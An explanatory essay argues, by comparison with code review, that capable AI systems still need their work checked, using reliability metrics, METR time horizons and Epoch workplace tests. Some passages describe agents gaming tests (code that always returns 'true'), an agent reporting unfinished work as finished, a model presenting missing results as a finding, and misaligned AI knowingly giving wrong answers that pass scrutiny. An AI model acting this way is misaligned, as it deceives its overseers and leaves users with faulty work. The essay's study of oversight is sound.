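# Why capable AI systems may still need checking: the comparison with code review

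## The argument and the practice of code review

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Many software companies and open-source projects review changes this way, whether they come from their best engineers or from beginners. Some AI developers and researchers now draw on this practice to argue that an AI system that can write excellent software, or do other difficult work, may still need someone or something else to check its output. People easily confuse the judgement that an author is very able with the judgement that the author's work can go unchecked, and the comparison separates the two.

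### One change, from draft to acceptance

Suppose an engineer at Google wants to correct a calendar program that shows some meetings an hour late after the clocks change. She edits the code in her own workspace and uploads a snapshot of the change to the company's review tool. Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs describe the process in *Critique*. The upload starts automatic analysers, which look for style violations and other problems, and the tool shows her the difference between the old code and the new (the "diff") as her reviewer will see it. When she sends the change to a colleague, the project's tests run as well, and a failed test blocks the change. The colleague reads the diff and comments on it. Perhaps he asks what happens to a meeting that starts during the hour the clock repeats in autumn. She has to respond to each unresolved comment by changing the code or replying, and this may take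 several rounds. When he is satisfied he marks the change "looks good to me", and she commits it to the shared code, provided the automatic checks find nothing. In an emergency she can force the commit, and a colleague reviews it afterwards.

Other platforms use different terms for much the same steps. On GitHub, which hosts a great deal of open-source software, a proposed change is called a pull request, and merging it means accepting it into the code. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer can comment without a verdict, approve the change, or request changes.

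Senior engineers have their code reviewed too. According to its published account of the process, Google requires three approvals for a change. Another engineer must agree that the code does what its author claims and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase must agree that the change belongs there, and someone with a company qualification in the programming language must agree that it follows the language's conventions. A tech lead who owns the code and holds the qualification can give the last two approvals herself but still needs the first from somebody else, while an intern needs all three from other people. Changes generated by a program also go to a reviewer, though for low-risk ones Google uses designated people who can approve changes anywhere in the codebase.

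Engineers do not take to code review naturally. Google acknowledges that it can cause anxiety in even the most capable engineers, and that newcomers often find it intimidating. Almost all come to expect it and to value the questions. Few experienced engineers feel insulted by review, partly because the institution has taught them not to.

### Capability, reliability and the words for checking

An agent here may be a person or an AI system. An "AI agent" is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. Capability means either the hardest task an agent can solve or the share of tasks in which it succeeds. Reliability means how dependably the agent does what it can do.

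*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its four-part definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to define the term explicitly. A reliable agent gives the same result on repeated runs (consistency), keeps working when someone rephrases the instruction or reorders the data (robustness), signals through its stated confidence when it is likely to fail (predictability), and does limited harm when it fails (safety, in a narrow sense). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on their surroundings or keep a memory.

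Two imaginary agents that each complete nine tasks in ten show why reliability is treated separately from the success rate. The first fails on every task that involves time zones and on no others, while the second fails at random. Their average capability is the same, but an employer can send the time-zone work elsewhere and let the first agent do the rest unchecked, whereas any of the second agent's work could be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues hold that all four parts of reliability are independent of raw capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a modest one highly reliable within its range. In their tests of 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

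A specification states what the work is supposed to do. Verification means establishing, by reading, testing or proof, that the work meets a stated standard. Oversight is broader and covers any arrangement that lets someone other than the agent examine its work or conduct and correct or stop it. The colleague who asks about the repeated hour is overseeing the change. He is also verifying it, to the extent that someone has said what the calendar should do in that hour. If nobody has, he has found a gap in the specification that testing against it would not have revealed.

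Programmers have long asked how far a reviewer's responsibility extends. In 2007 developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, discussed a draft "reviewer's statement of oversight". According to a message from Richter (2007), the draft had the reviewer vouch that a change was a worthwhile addition and free of serious known issues. One developer, Mark Gross, wanted to remove "worthwhile" and limit the statement to the correctness of the code. Under his version, the reviewer would verify the code without having to judge whether the change should be made at all.

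### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Skilled people make errors.
2. Greater skill makes errors rarer but does not remove them.
3. Where the work matters, a check by someone else costs less than the errors it prevents.
4. AI systems are like skilled people in these respects.
5. So capable AI systems should have their work checked.

The first three premises are empirical claims about people, and hardly anyone would dispute the first. The second is supported by evidence of how skilled people make mistakes. *Reducing number entry errors*, a paper about people who key figures into machines, notes that the more skilled users are, the less attention they pay to outcomes that should be routine, so slips can go unnoticed until they do damage. Gerald Weinberg gave a different reason in his 1971 book *The Psychology of Computer Programming*, in a passage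 reproduced in *RISE*. He observed that a programmer who sees a program as an extension of his own ego will not be trying to find all the errors in it. Google adds that even the best engineer can only give feedback on her own change from an author's point of view. None of these problems comes from a lack of ability, so it is doubtful that more ability would fix them.

Premise 3 is the one that working engineers contest. The blog post *socialize the plan* (2026) reports that most of the senior engineers and engineering leaders its author knows have always quietly doubted the value of review, because the data on defects do not justify the expense. The post argues for putting more of the effort into monitoring, automation and training. Google considers it more important that other engineers can understand a change than that a reviewer catches bugs in it. Premise 3 therefore leaves out some of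 what review is for, but the argument needs it to hold only for work where an error would have serious consequences.

The analogy depends on premise 4, which combines several claims: AI systems err, greater capability does not remove their errors, and checking them is worth the effort. Researchers can test each of these claims on AI systems directly, and once they have, nobody needs to infer the answer from human engineers. The comparison still works well for a narrower purpose, which is answering someone who argues "this system is brilliant, so its work needs no review." That argument assumes that brilliance makes review unnecessary, and the tech lead who still needs a colleague's approval is a counterexample.

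The comparison is also imperfect in some respects. In the December 2025 post *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, the PyTorch developer ezyang describes an ideal of review among long-time senior teammates, in which the reviewer trusts the author's low-level decisions and focuses on the bigger picture. That trust comes from a shared history. ezyang writes that language models, by contrast, lack memory and have to rediscover the system on every run. Products that store notes between runs have since narrowed this gap, but a reviewer's confidence in a colleague of ten years does not carry over to a model that replaced its predecessor last month.

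### Mistakes and wrong aims

The conclusion that AI systems "should have their work checked" can be read in two ways. The modest reading is that capable agents make mistakes, and a check catches some of them. The stronger reading is that an agent's aims may also be wrong, so its intentions need checking as well as its output.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind strategy paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes mistakes from misalignment by what the system knows. In a mistake, the AI system causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving a confident answer that survives human scrutiny when it knows the answer to be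 wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that training has made instinctive and harm that the system does not try to conceal. In research on human error, *Reducing number entry errors* similarly separates slips and mistakes from deliberate violations, such as inflating an expenses claim.

One AI agent might repair the calendar and overlook the hour that repeats when the clocks go back. Another might notice the repeated hour, see that no test covers it, and report the job finished anyway. Their diffs may be identical, so a reviewer who finds the fault has good evidence that the work was faulty but almost none about which agent wrote it. A long list of bugs in AI-written code is likewise evidence that AI agents make mistakes, but not that they have wrong aims. Nor would a short list show that an agent's aims are right, since an agent with a wrong aim could pursue it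 carefully and make few mistakes.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to put part of this distinction into numbers. They ask a model the same question many times and split its error into two terms:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model picks the same wrong option every time. Variance is the scatter, as when it picks a different option on each attempt. In experiments with models from 2025, Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, the split between bias and variance does not exactly match the two readings. High variance is a reason to suspect unreliability, but high bias could come from ignorance or from a wrong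 aim, and telling these apart takes other evidence. A model with a false belief about time zones, for example, will be wrong in the same way on every run, though its aims may be good.

The readings also call for different remedies. Shah and colleagues expect testing and other ordinary safety engineering to work about as well against AI mistakes as against human ones, and the first remedy they list is making the system more capable. They rate severe harm from mistakes as much less likely than severe harm from misalignment. Their proposed defences against misalignment include treating the system as an untrusted insider, with restricted access and constant monitoring. Code review between colleagues is closer to the first approach. Sadowski and colleagues name trust as one of the principles behind Google's tool, which lets authors deal with minor comments without another round of checking. Because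 the practice is built on good faith, it supports the modest reading well but offers little support for the stronger one.

### The argument in use, and the case against it

In OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, published in December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that no one can assume code-generating systems to be "trustworthy or correct", and concluded that "we must check their work". They wrote that flaws might enter the code "accidentally or intentionally". Their remedy was an AI reviewer that examines every pull request inside the company. In a talk under the same title, Trębacz said they chose code review as a form of oversight because developers already use and trust it, so nobody has to persuade them to adopt a new routine.

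Trębacz and colleagues also give premise 3 a form precise enough to calculate with. A reviewer's comment is worth making, on their account, to the extent that this quantity is large:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, a review comment has a 60 percent chance of being right and, if right, would save ten hours of repair. The author needs one hour to look into it, and a false alarm wastes two more. On average, the comment saves 6 − 1 − 0.8 = 4.2 hours. If the flaw is a misspelt note that would take six minutes to repair, the comment instead loses about 1.7 hours on average, and the reviewer should keep quiet. The case for checking therefore depends on the stakes and on how often the checker is right, as well as on the author's fallibility.

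The opposing argument has force here. It holds that a sufficiently capable system would not make the mistakes in question, so a weaker checker would only slow it down. In some domains this is true. A club player with a veto over a modern chess program's moves would block good moves far more often than bad ones. In the formula's terms, P(correct) is so low that almost every objection does more harm than good. This can happen even while the program still makes occasional errors, because the checker cannot tell which moves they are. But chess is a favourable case for the argument, because the rules define winning and no one has to ask whether the program understood the assignment. The argument also answers only the modest reading, since greater capability would not by itself correct a wrong aim.

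The boldest published version of the argument about software is *The End of Code Review*, by Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Monperrus argues that agents can meet every goal of review more cheaply than people can, that human review of agent-written code gives false assurance and creates a backlog, and that mandatory human inspection of most routine changes already costs more than it is worth. He points out that people struggle to spot a subtle error in hundreds of lines of plausible code, and tend to approve a change because it looks right and the tests pass. Much of his evidence that agents can take over consists of benchmark scores, which measure capability but don't show how the remaining failures are distributed. He still wants an independent agent to review the first agent's code, and he keeps human oversight for high-stakes decisions, such as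 those about security-critical code in regulated systems.

The software company StrongDM has gone further in practice. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the rules of an AI team there, including "Code must not be reviewed by humans". The team found early on that its agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test, so it began judging the software against scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do. It often stores these scenarios outside the codebase so that an agent cannot rewrite them to suit the code. Monperrus and McCarthy both reject premise 3 for human readers of routine code, but neither rejects the conclusion that something other than the author should check the work.

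Practitioners remain divided. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that some think human review is no longer necessary, while others fear that without it developers will stop understanding their own software. In the public GitHub projects they sampled, the share of accepted agent-written pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. They caution that such trends depend on whether the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer or as the author. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones in the first case, and less in the second.

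## How an agent can be capable and still unreliable

### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents take the same test of 100 tasks. Agent A solves the same 60 tasks every time and fails the same 40. Agent B has a 60 percent chance of solving any given task, so it solves a different set each time. Both score about 60 percent on a single run, so the difference shows up only when the test is repeated.

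| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in five tries at a task | 60% | 99% |
| Five successes in five tries at a task | 60% | 8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

Agent A gets the same result every time it tries a given task. Agent B succeeds on each try with probability 0.6, so in five tries it fails every time with probability 0.4⁵, about 1 percent, and succeeds every time with probability 0.6⁵, about 8 percent. Researchers write pass@k for the chance of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k for the chance that all k tries succeed. A mathematician with proof-checking software should prefer agent B, since she can run it five times and keep whichever proof passes. Agent A is the better choice for an airline that wants five customers with the same claim to get the same correct answer.

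The last row of the table uses a measure from Rabanser and colleagues. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a particular task, then

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. An agent that fails everything scores 1, so the measure is only useful alongside the success rate. A handful of runs also makes an erratic agent look steadier than it is, just as a short series of coin tosses often comes out lopsided. If someone estimated p from five runs of each task, agent B would score about 0.23 on average, although its true consistency is 0.04.

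### Fifteen models under repeated testing

Real models fall somewhere between the two agents. To find out where, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require a general assistant to browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

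Each model attempted each task five times. Where possible, the team set the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Some variation remains even then because of rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load. The team then reworded each instruction in five ways, made tools fail at random 20 percent of the time, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was and had a language model check the record of the run for broken rules.

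These tests feed twelve measures, grouped under the four parts of reliability. Consistency averages three things: whether the outcomes match from run to run, whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether the runs cost about the same. For robustness the measure is a ratio:

robustness = success rate under changed conditions ÷ success rate under normal conditions (at most 1)

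An agent whose success rate drops from 80 percent to 60 percent when someone rewords its instructions scores 0.75 on that test, which is the second rate divided by the first. Using a ratio means a weak model doesn't lose points just because its success rate was low to begin with.

Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence c with the result y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

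predictability = 1 − average of (c − y)²

This formula penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. An agent is poorly calibrated if, for example, it claims 90 percent confidence and is right 55 percent of the time. It discriminates poorly if its confidence is no higher on the tasks it gets right than on the ones it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of its tasks and states 70 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.79, but a reviewer with time to check only a third of its work cannot use its stated confidence to choose which third. An agent with the same success rate that states 95 percent confidence when it is right and 30 percent when it is wrong scores 0.97, and its reviewer can check the low-confidence tasks first.

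Safety takes the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule and multiplies it by the average severity of those violations, which a language model rates at 0.25, 0.5 or 1:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The safety formula has a little of the same weakness, since an agent that breaks a rule of medium severity in one task out of ten gets 0.95, the same score as an agent that does the worst possible thing in one task out of twenty.

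Over the 24 months the models span, overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low in every model. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than their predecessors. From run to run, the models tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

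In the robustness tests, most models performed well when a tool broke down or a database changed its format. Yet some had trouble when a customer reworded the same request, which a human clerk would find easier to handle than a broken tool.

The study has limits. With 26 tasks on τ-bench, a single task moves the success rate by almost four percentage points. The team ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and another might produce a different profile. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgement. Setting the temperature to zero probably makes the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. Faulty tasks, on the other hand, made them look less reliable. Predictability and safety were higher for almost every agent on the corrected subset of τ-bench than on the full set. An agent that solves a task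 confidently but is graded against a wrong answer key looks overconfident, so some of the unreliability that researchers find in agents comes from the benchmarks.

The newest models in the study also predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the finding that reliability lags behind capability is well supported up to mid-2026 but needs to be tested again on newer models. Rabanser and colleagues note that a high score would not show that an agent's aims are right.

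### How errors add up over a long task

Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. If a task has 100 steps and every step has to be right, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the task 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). An agent that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time will complete it 90 percent of the time. Few people watching the two agents for ten steps would notice the difference.

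The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. The result can change a lot if either assumption is false. If the 99 percent agent made just as many errors but made them in bunches of ten, as it might if most of them came from one misunderstanding, about 90 percent of its tasks would contain no error. It would also complete about 90 percent of its tasks if its errors were scattered but it noticed and repaired nine out of ten of them. Catching errors can therefore help as much as making a tenth as many. A separate checker can catch some of them, provided it doesn't miss the same ones as the agent.

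The best-known measurements of how success falls with length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures the length of a task by the time a human expert needs for it, whatever time the AI takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation runs each model on a large set of software tasks and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which that chance is one half, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it is four fifths. In a technical note, METR (2026) gives the relation between them:

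horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50 percent horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was much shorter, at 25 minutes according to a forum post by tdko. Those two numbers imply a β of about 0.8. Extending the same curve gives a 90 percent horizon of about nine minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute, though the half-minute figure is an extrapolation and could be well off. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, someone who heard that GPT-5 could do "two-hour tasks" and gave it twenty-minute jobs without checking them would have received failed work about one time in six.

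The curve also shows that simple compounding does not describe GPT-5 very well. If GPT-5 had failed at a constant rate for each minute of human work, its 80 percent horizon would have been about a third of its 50 percent horizon, or 44 minutes. The actual figure was little more than half that. GPT-5 failed more often on short tasks than a constant rate would predict, and less often on very long ones.

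A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for the model. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its outcome consistency on these tasks is therefore at least two thirds, much nearer to agent A's than to agent B's. But METR runs each task only six times. A model that solves a task 90 percent of the time will solve it in all six runs more often than not, so GPT-5 would probably fail occasionally on some of the tasks it "always" solved.

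Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models using a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the models rose steadily with the time a task takes humans over most of the range, but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the risk of failure does not rise evenly with each extra minute of work. The kind of failure may also change with length. In the experiments by Hägele and colleagues, the scattered part of a model's error became a larger share of the whole when the model reasoned and acted for longer.

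Horizons have since grown well beyond GPT-5's. Using METR's data, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a 50 percent horizon of about 4.9 hours. It argues that the 80 percent horizon, which is always much shorter, is a better guide to how much work people can hand over without review. For Claude Opus 4.6, released about two and a half months later, the 50 percent estimate was roughly 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) warns against taking that number literally, because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of those it had to guess how long a person would need. It has since marked all estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

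METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more certain than its estimate of any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if METR had misjudged human times by as much as individual people differ from one another, every horizon could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Someone deciding which jobs an agent can do alone could then mistake a horizon of half a day's work for one of a full day.

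METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. For instance, when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

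These horizons describe well-specified tasks that a program can mark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of models. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam puts the leading models' 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. The estimate from OpenAI's data is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes, and the estimate from Google's is 177 times shorter, or about 9 minutes.

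Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam uses the same models on both sides, the gap shrinks to factors of 33 and 41. The benchmark side is also extrapolated from a general index of capability, and some of the jobs people give a model at work may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses. Still, these problems are unlikely to explain all of a gap of more than thirtyfold. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests on it.

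### Equal on an index, unequal at work

The research group Epoch AI has tested how well general scores predict performance in a particular job. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks taken from the work of Epoch's staff. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

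An earlier round of the same project shows what such a percentage means. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to writing short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task has a rubric listing what a human employee's work would have to get right, and the score is the share of the list that the model's work satisfies (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leading models then, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65 percent. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected any of this work or sent it back for revision if a person had handed it in. The points a model misses may also be the hard ones. For example, the models could propose promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

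The 17-point gap separates capability from reliability less cleanly than the comparison of agents A and B does, because an average rubric score also measures capability, but on different tasks. The gap does show that two models can tie on a broad index and differ a good deal in one workplace. An index also hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the index scores of the earlier pair by field. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

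Epoch's ranking also does not carry over to other people's work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though they judged it bad at software engineering. Epoch's scores come from only a handful of tasks at one small organisation, so they are weak evidence about which model is better in general, but they are good evidence that an employer cannot rely on an index and has to try the model on the work in question.

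### Where people go wrong and where models do

People who review human work know roughly where to expect mistakes. Authors make them at the limits of their knowledge and when they are tired or distracted. An engineer who is shaky on time zones will probably make her mistakes there, and she may well tell her reviewer that she is unsure when she submits the change. If she has handled the difficult parts well, the reviewer can reasonably spend less time on the easy ones. These expectations are imperfect, because experts also slip on routine work when their attention drifts, but colleagues know that and have some idea of when it happens.

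A reviewer's sense of how much work a task involves is a less useful guide when the author is a model. Fithian's flat region is some of the clearest evidence. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, so in that range the amount of work involved is almost no help in predicting whether a model will succeed. Similarly, the tasks in METR's data that GPT-5 always solved took human experts about as long as those it never solved. xAI's Grok 4 could complete some tasks that take a person an hour or more, but failed on tasks that take a few seconds. Such failures on short tasks flatten the fitted curve and lower the 80 percent horizon much more than the 50 percent one.

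In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, which is skilled work. But it set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22 percent of the runs could return no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A research assistant able to design the experiment would probably have wondered why so many answers were missing. Nobody would have expected such a basic error from the experiment's design alone.

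People who follow AI call this unevenness "jaggedness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick described Fable 5.2 as "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work). The label suggests strong abilities with gaps between them, which fits the evidence better than the idea that models err at random. Over most of METR's range, tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. In Epoch's tests, the models did better on clearly defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than on ones that needed judgement or a sense of Epoch's style. Reviewers can learn such patterns, but they have to learn them from the model's own record, because experience with human colleagues will sometimes lead them to check the wrong places.

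A capable agent can also be unreliable because its model is sensitive to wording. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer may write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan", and an agent may handle one request properly and fail on the other. Someone who has seen the agent handle the first would be unlikely to test the second.

### Whether enough capability would bring reliability

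Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving a model's accuracy guarantees reliability only when the accuracy becomes perfect. An agent that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state complete confidence every time. Below perfect accuracy, two models with the same success rate can still differ as agents A and B do. Current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy.

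The objection is stronger on consistency than the reply suggests. If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency must be at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.04 at a success rate of 60 percent, 0.64 at 90 percent and 0.96 at 99 percent. Greater capability therefore raises the minimum consistency long before the agent is perfect, so the two are not quite independent.

For robustness and safety, the objection can fail even when an agent scores 100 percent. A perfect benchmark score covers only the instructions as the benchmark words them, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that a model's success may drop sharply when the input changes slightly. An agent can also complete a task correctly but break a rule along the way. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that skips the identity check because a caller gives his booking reference without being asked, and then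 changes the booking as requested. The task counts as a success because the caller was the real customer, but someone who guessed the booking reference could have made the same change.

The objection is often right for a task that stays the same. METR has found very similar trends in the 50 and 80 percent time horizons, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly. Epoch, for example, dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work.

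But when an agent improves, people usually give it longer and harder work. The agent described earlier gets 99 percent of its steps right and completes 37 percent of its 100-step tasks. If its successor makes a tenth as many errors but is given 1,000-step tasks, it also completes 37 percent of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The new agent is far more capable, yet the same share of its tasks fail, and each failure spoils a task ten times as long.

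People may stop supervising an agent as it works. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish agents whose output a person approves before it takes effect from agents whose output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant when a person approves its output, but it may be unacceptable when it acts without approval, because every failure takes effect before anyone has seen it.

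## What code review does for human engineers

Having a person approve an agent's work helps only if that person notices what is wrong with it. Researchers have studied for fifty years how well programmers notice problems in each other's code. They have found that reviewers do worse than the popularity of code review would suggest.

### Fagan's inspections at IBM

The first systematic evidence comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes an inspection procedure that programmers had followed for about three years. The inspection team usually consisted of the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code, the tester, and a moderator who ran the meeting. The moderator preferably came from an unrelated project, so that he could be objective.

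An inspection had five steps. The first was an overview of the design, which the team could skip when inspecting code. The members then studied the material alone, using a list of the most common types of error from recent inspections. At the meeting, a reader paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others asked questions. When they found an error, the moderator noted its type and severity and the meeting moved on, because Fagan wanted no time spent on solutions. The author fixed the errors afterwards, and the moderator made sure that every one had been dealt with. If more than 5 percent of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again.

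Inspections were slow. Team members prepared at about 125 lines of code an hour and covered about 150 an hour in meetings. Sessions stopped after two hours because most teams found fewer errors if they continued. Fagan's rates imply that inspecting a thousand lines of operating system code took 90 to 100 person-hours.

He measured the outcome as a detection rate:

detection rate = errors found by inspection ÷ errors in the product before inspection

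In one systems project, design and code inspections together found about two thirds of all errors reported during development. The insurance company Aetna tried the method on a business program of 4,439 statements. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and unit testing found another 8, so inspections caught 82 percent of the errors found. No further errors turned up in acceptance testing or in six months of use. The program took 46.5 working days, including inspections, compared with the 62 that Aetna's estimating software had predicted.

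These rates are probably too high. Nobody can count all the errors in a program, so the rates are calculated using only the errors that were eventually found. Each rate also combines a design inspection with a code inspection, and either one alone would have found fewer errors. Two people wrote Aetna's program, and Fagan himself warned that such results depend on many factors.

Still, a team can use a rough detection rate to estimate how many errors it has missed. In Fagan's example, a team that catches half of all errors and finds ten in a module should expect about ten more to remain. A long list of corrected errors is therefore a reason to review the module again.

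Fagan also gave an early version of premise 3, that a check costs less than the errors it prevents. He estimated that an error costs 10 to 100 times less to repair early in development than late. *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections* mentions a large German company where correcting a defect found in testing cost 14.5 times as much as correcting one found in an inspection. Ratios like these vary a good deal between companies, and they don't measure how much time inspectors spend on code that has no errors.

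Later research weakened the case for the meeting. Fagan thought that the team found most errors together, but according to Tian's *Software Quality Engineering* (2007), later studies found that people detect most defects while preparing alone. CIO's *Rethinking software development, testing and inspection* describes an experiment that Adam Porter ran at Bell Laboratories with review teams of different sizes, from a single reader up to a formal inspection with Fagan's roles. Porter and his colleagues reported in 1997 that team size made no significant difference to the share of defects found. A company could therefore save most of the cost by having one colleague read the code at her desk.

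### Lighter reviews at Google and Microsoft

In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes at Google from 2014 to 2016. The median change modified 24 lines, and more than three quarters of changes had a single reviewer. The median review took less than four hours, compared with about 15 to 24 hours in earlier studies of AMD, Chrome OS and Microsoft. More than 80 percent of changes needed at most one round of corrections. Developers spent an average of about three hours a week reviewing.

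Logs record how quickly reviewers work but not what they contribute. To study this at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers from 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject.

Forty-four percent of the programmers ranked finding defects as their main reason for doing reviews, more than gave any other reason. Yet only 14 percent of the 570 review comments were about defects, while 29 percent suggested improvements that did not affect correctness, such as clearer names or the removal of unused code. The second most common category was questions and answers about what the change was for. Most of the comments on defects pointed out small logic errors, and only five of all the comments were about security. One senior developer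 had often seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code.

Sadowski and colleagues found something similar at Google. They asked 44 engineers about a change that a coworker had recently reviewed. Only two said the comments had found a bug, but all 44 considered Google's code review valuable.

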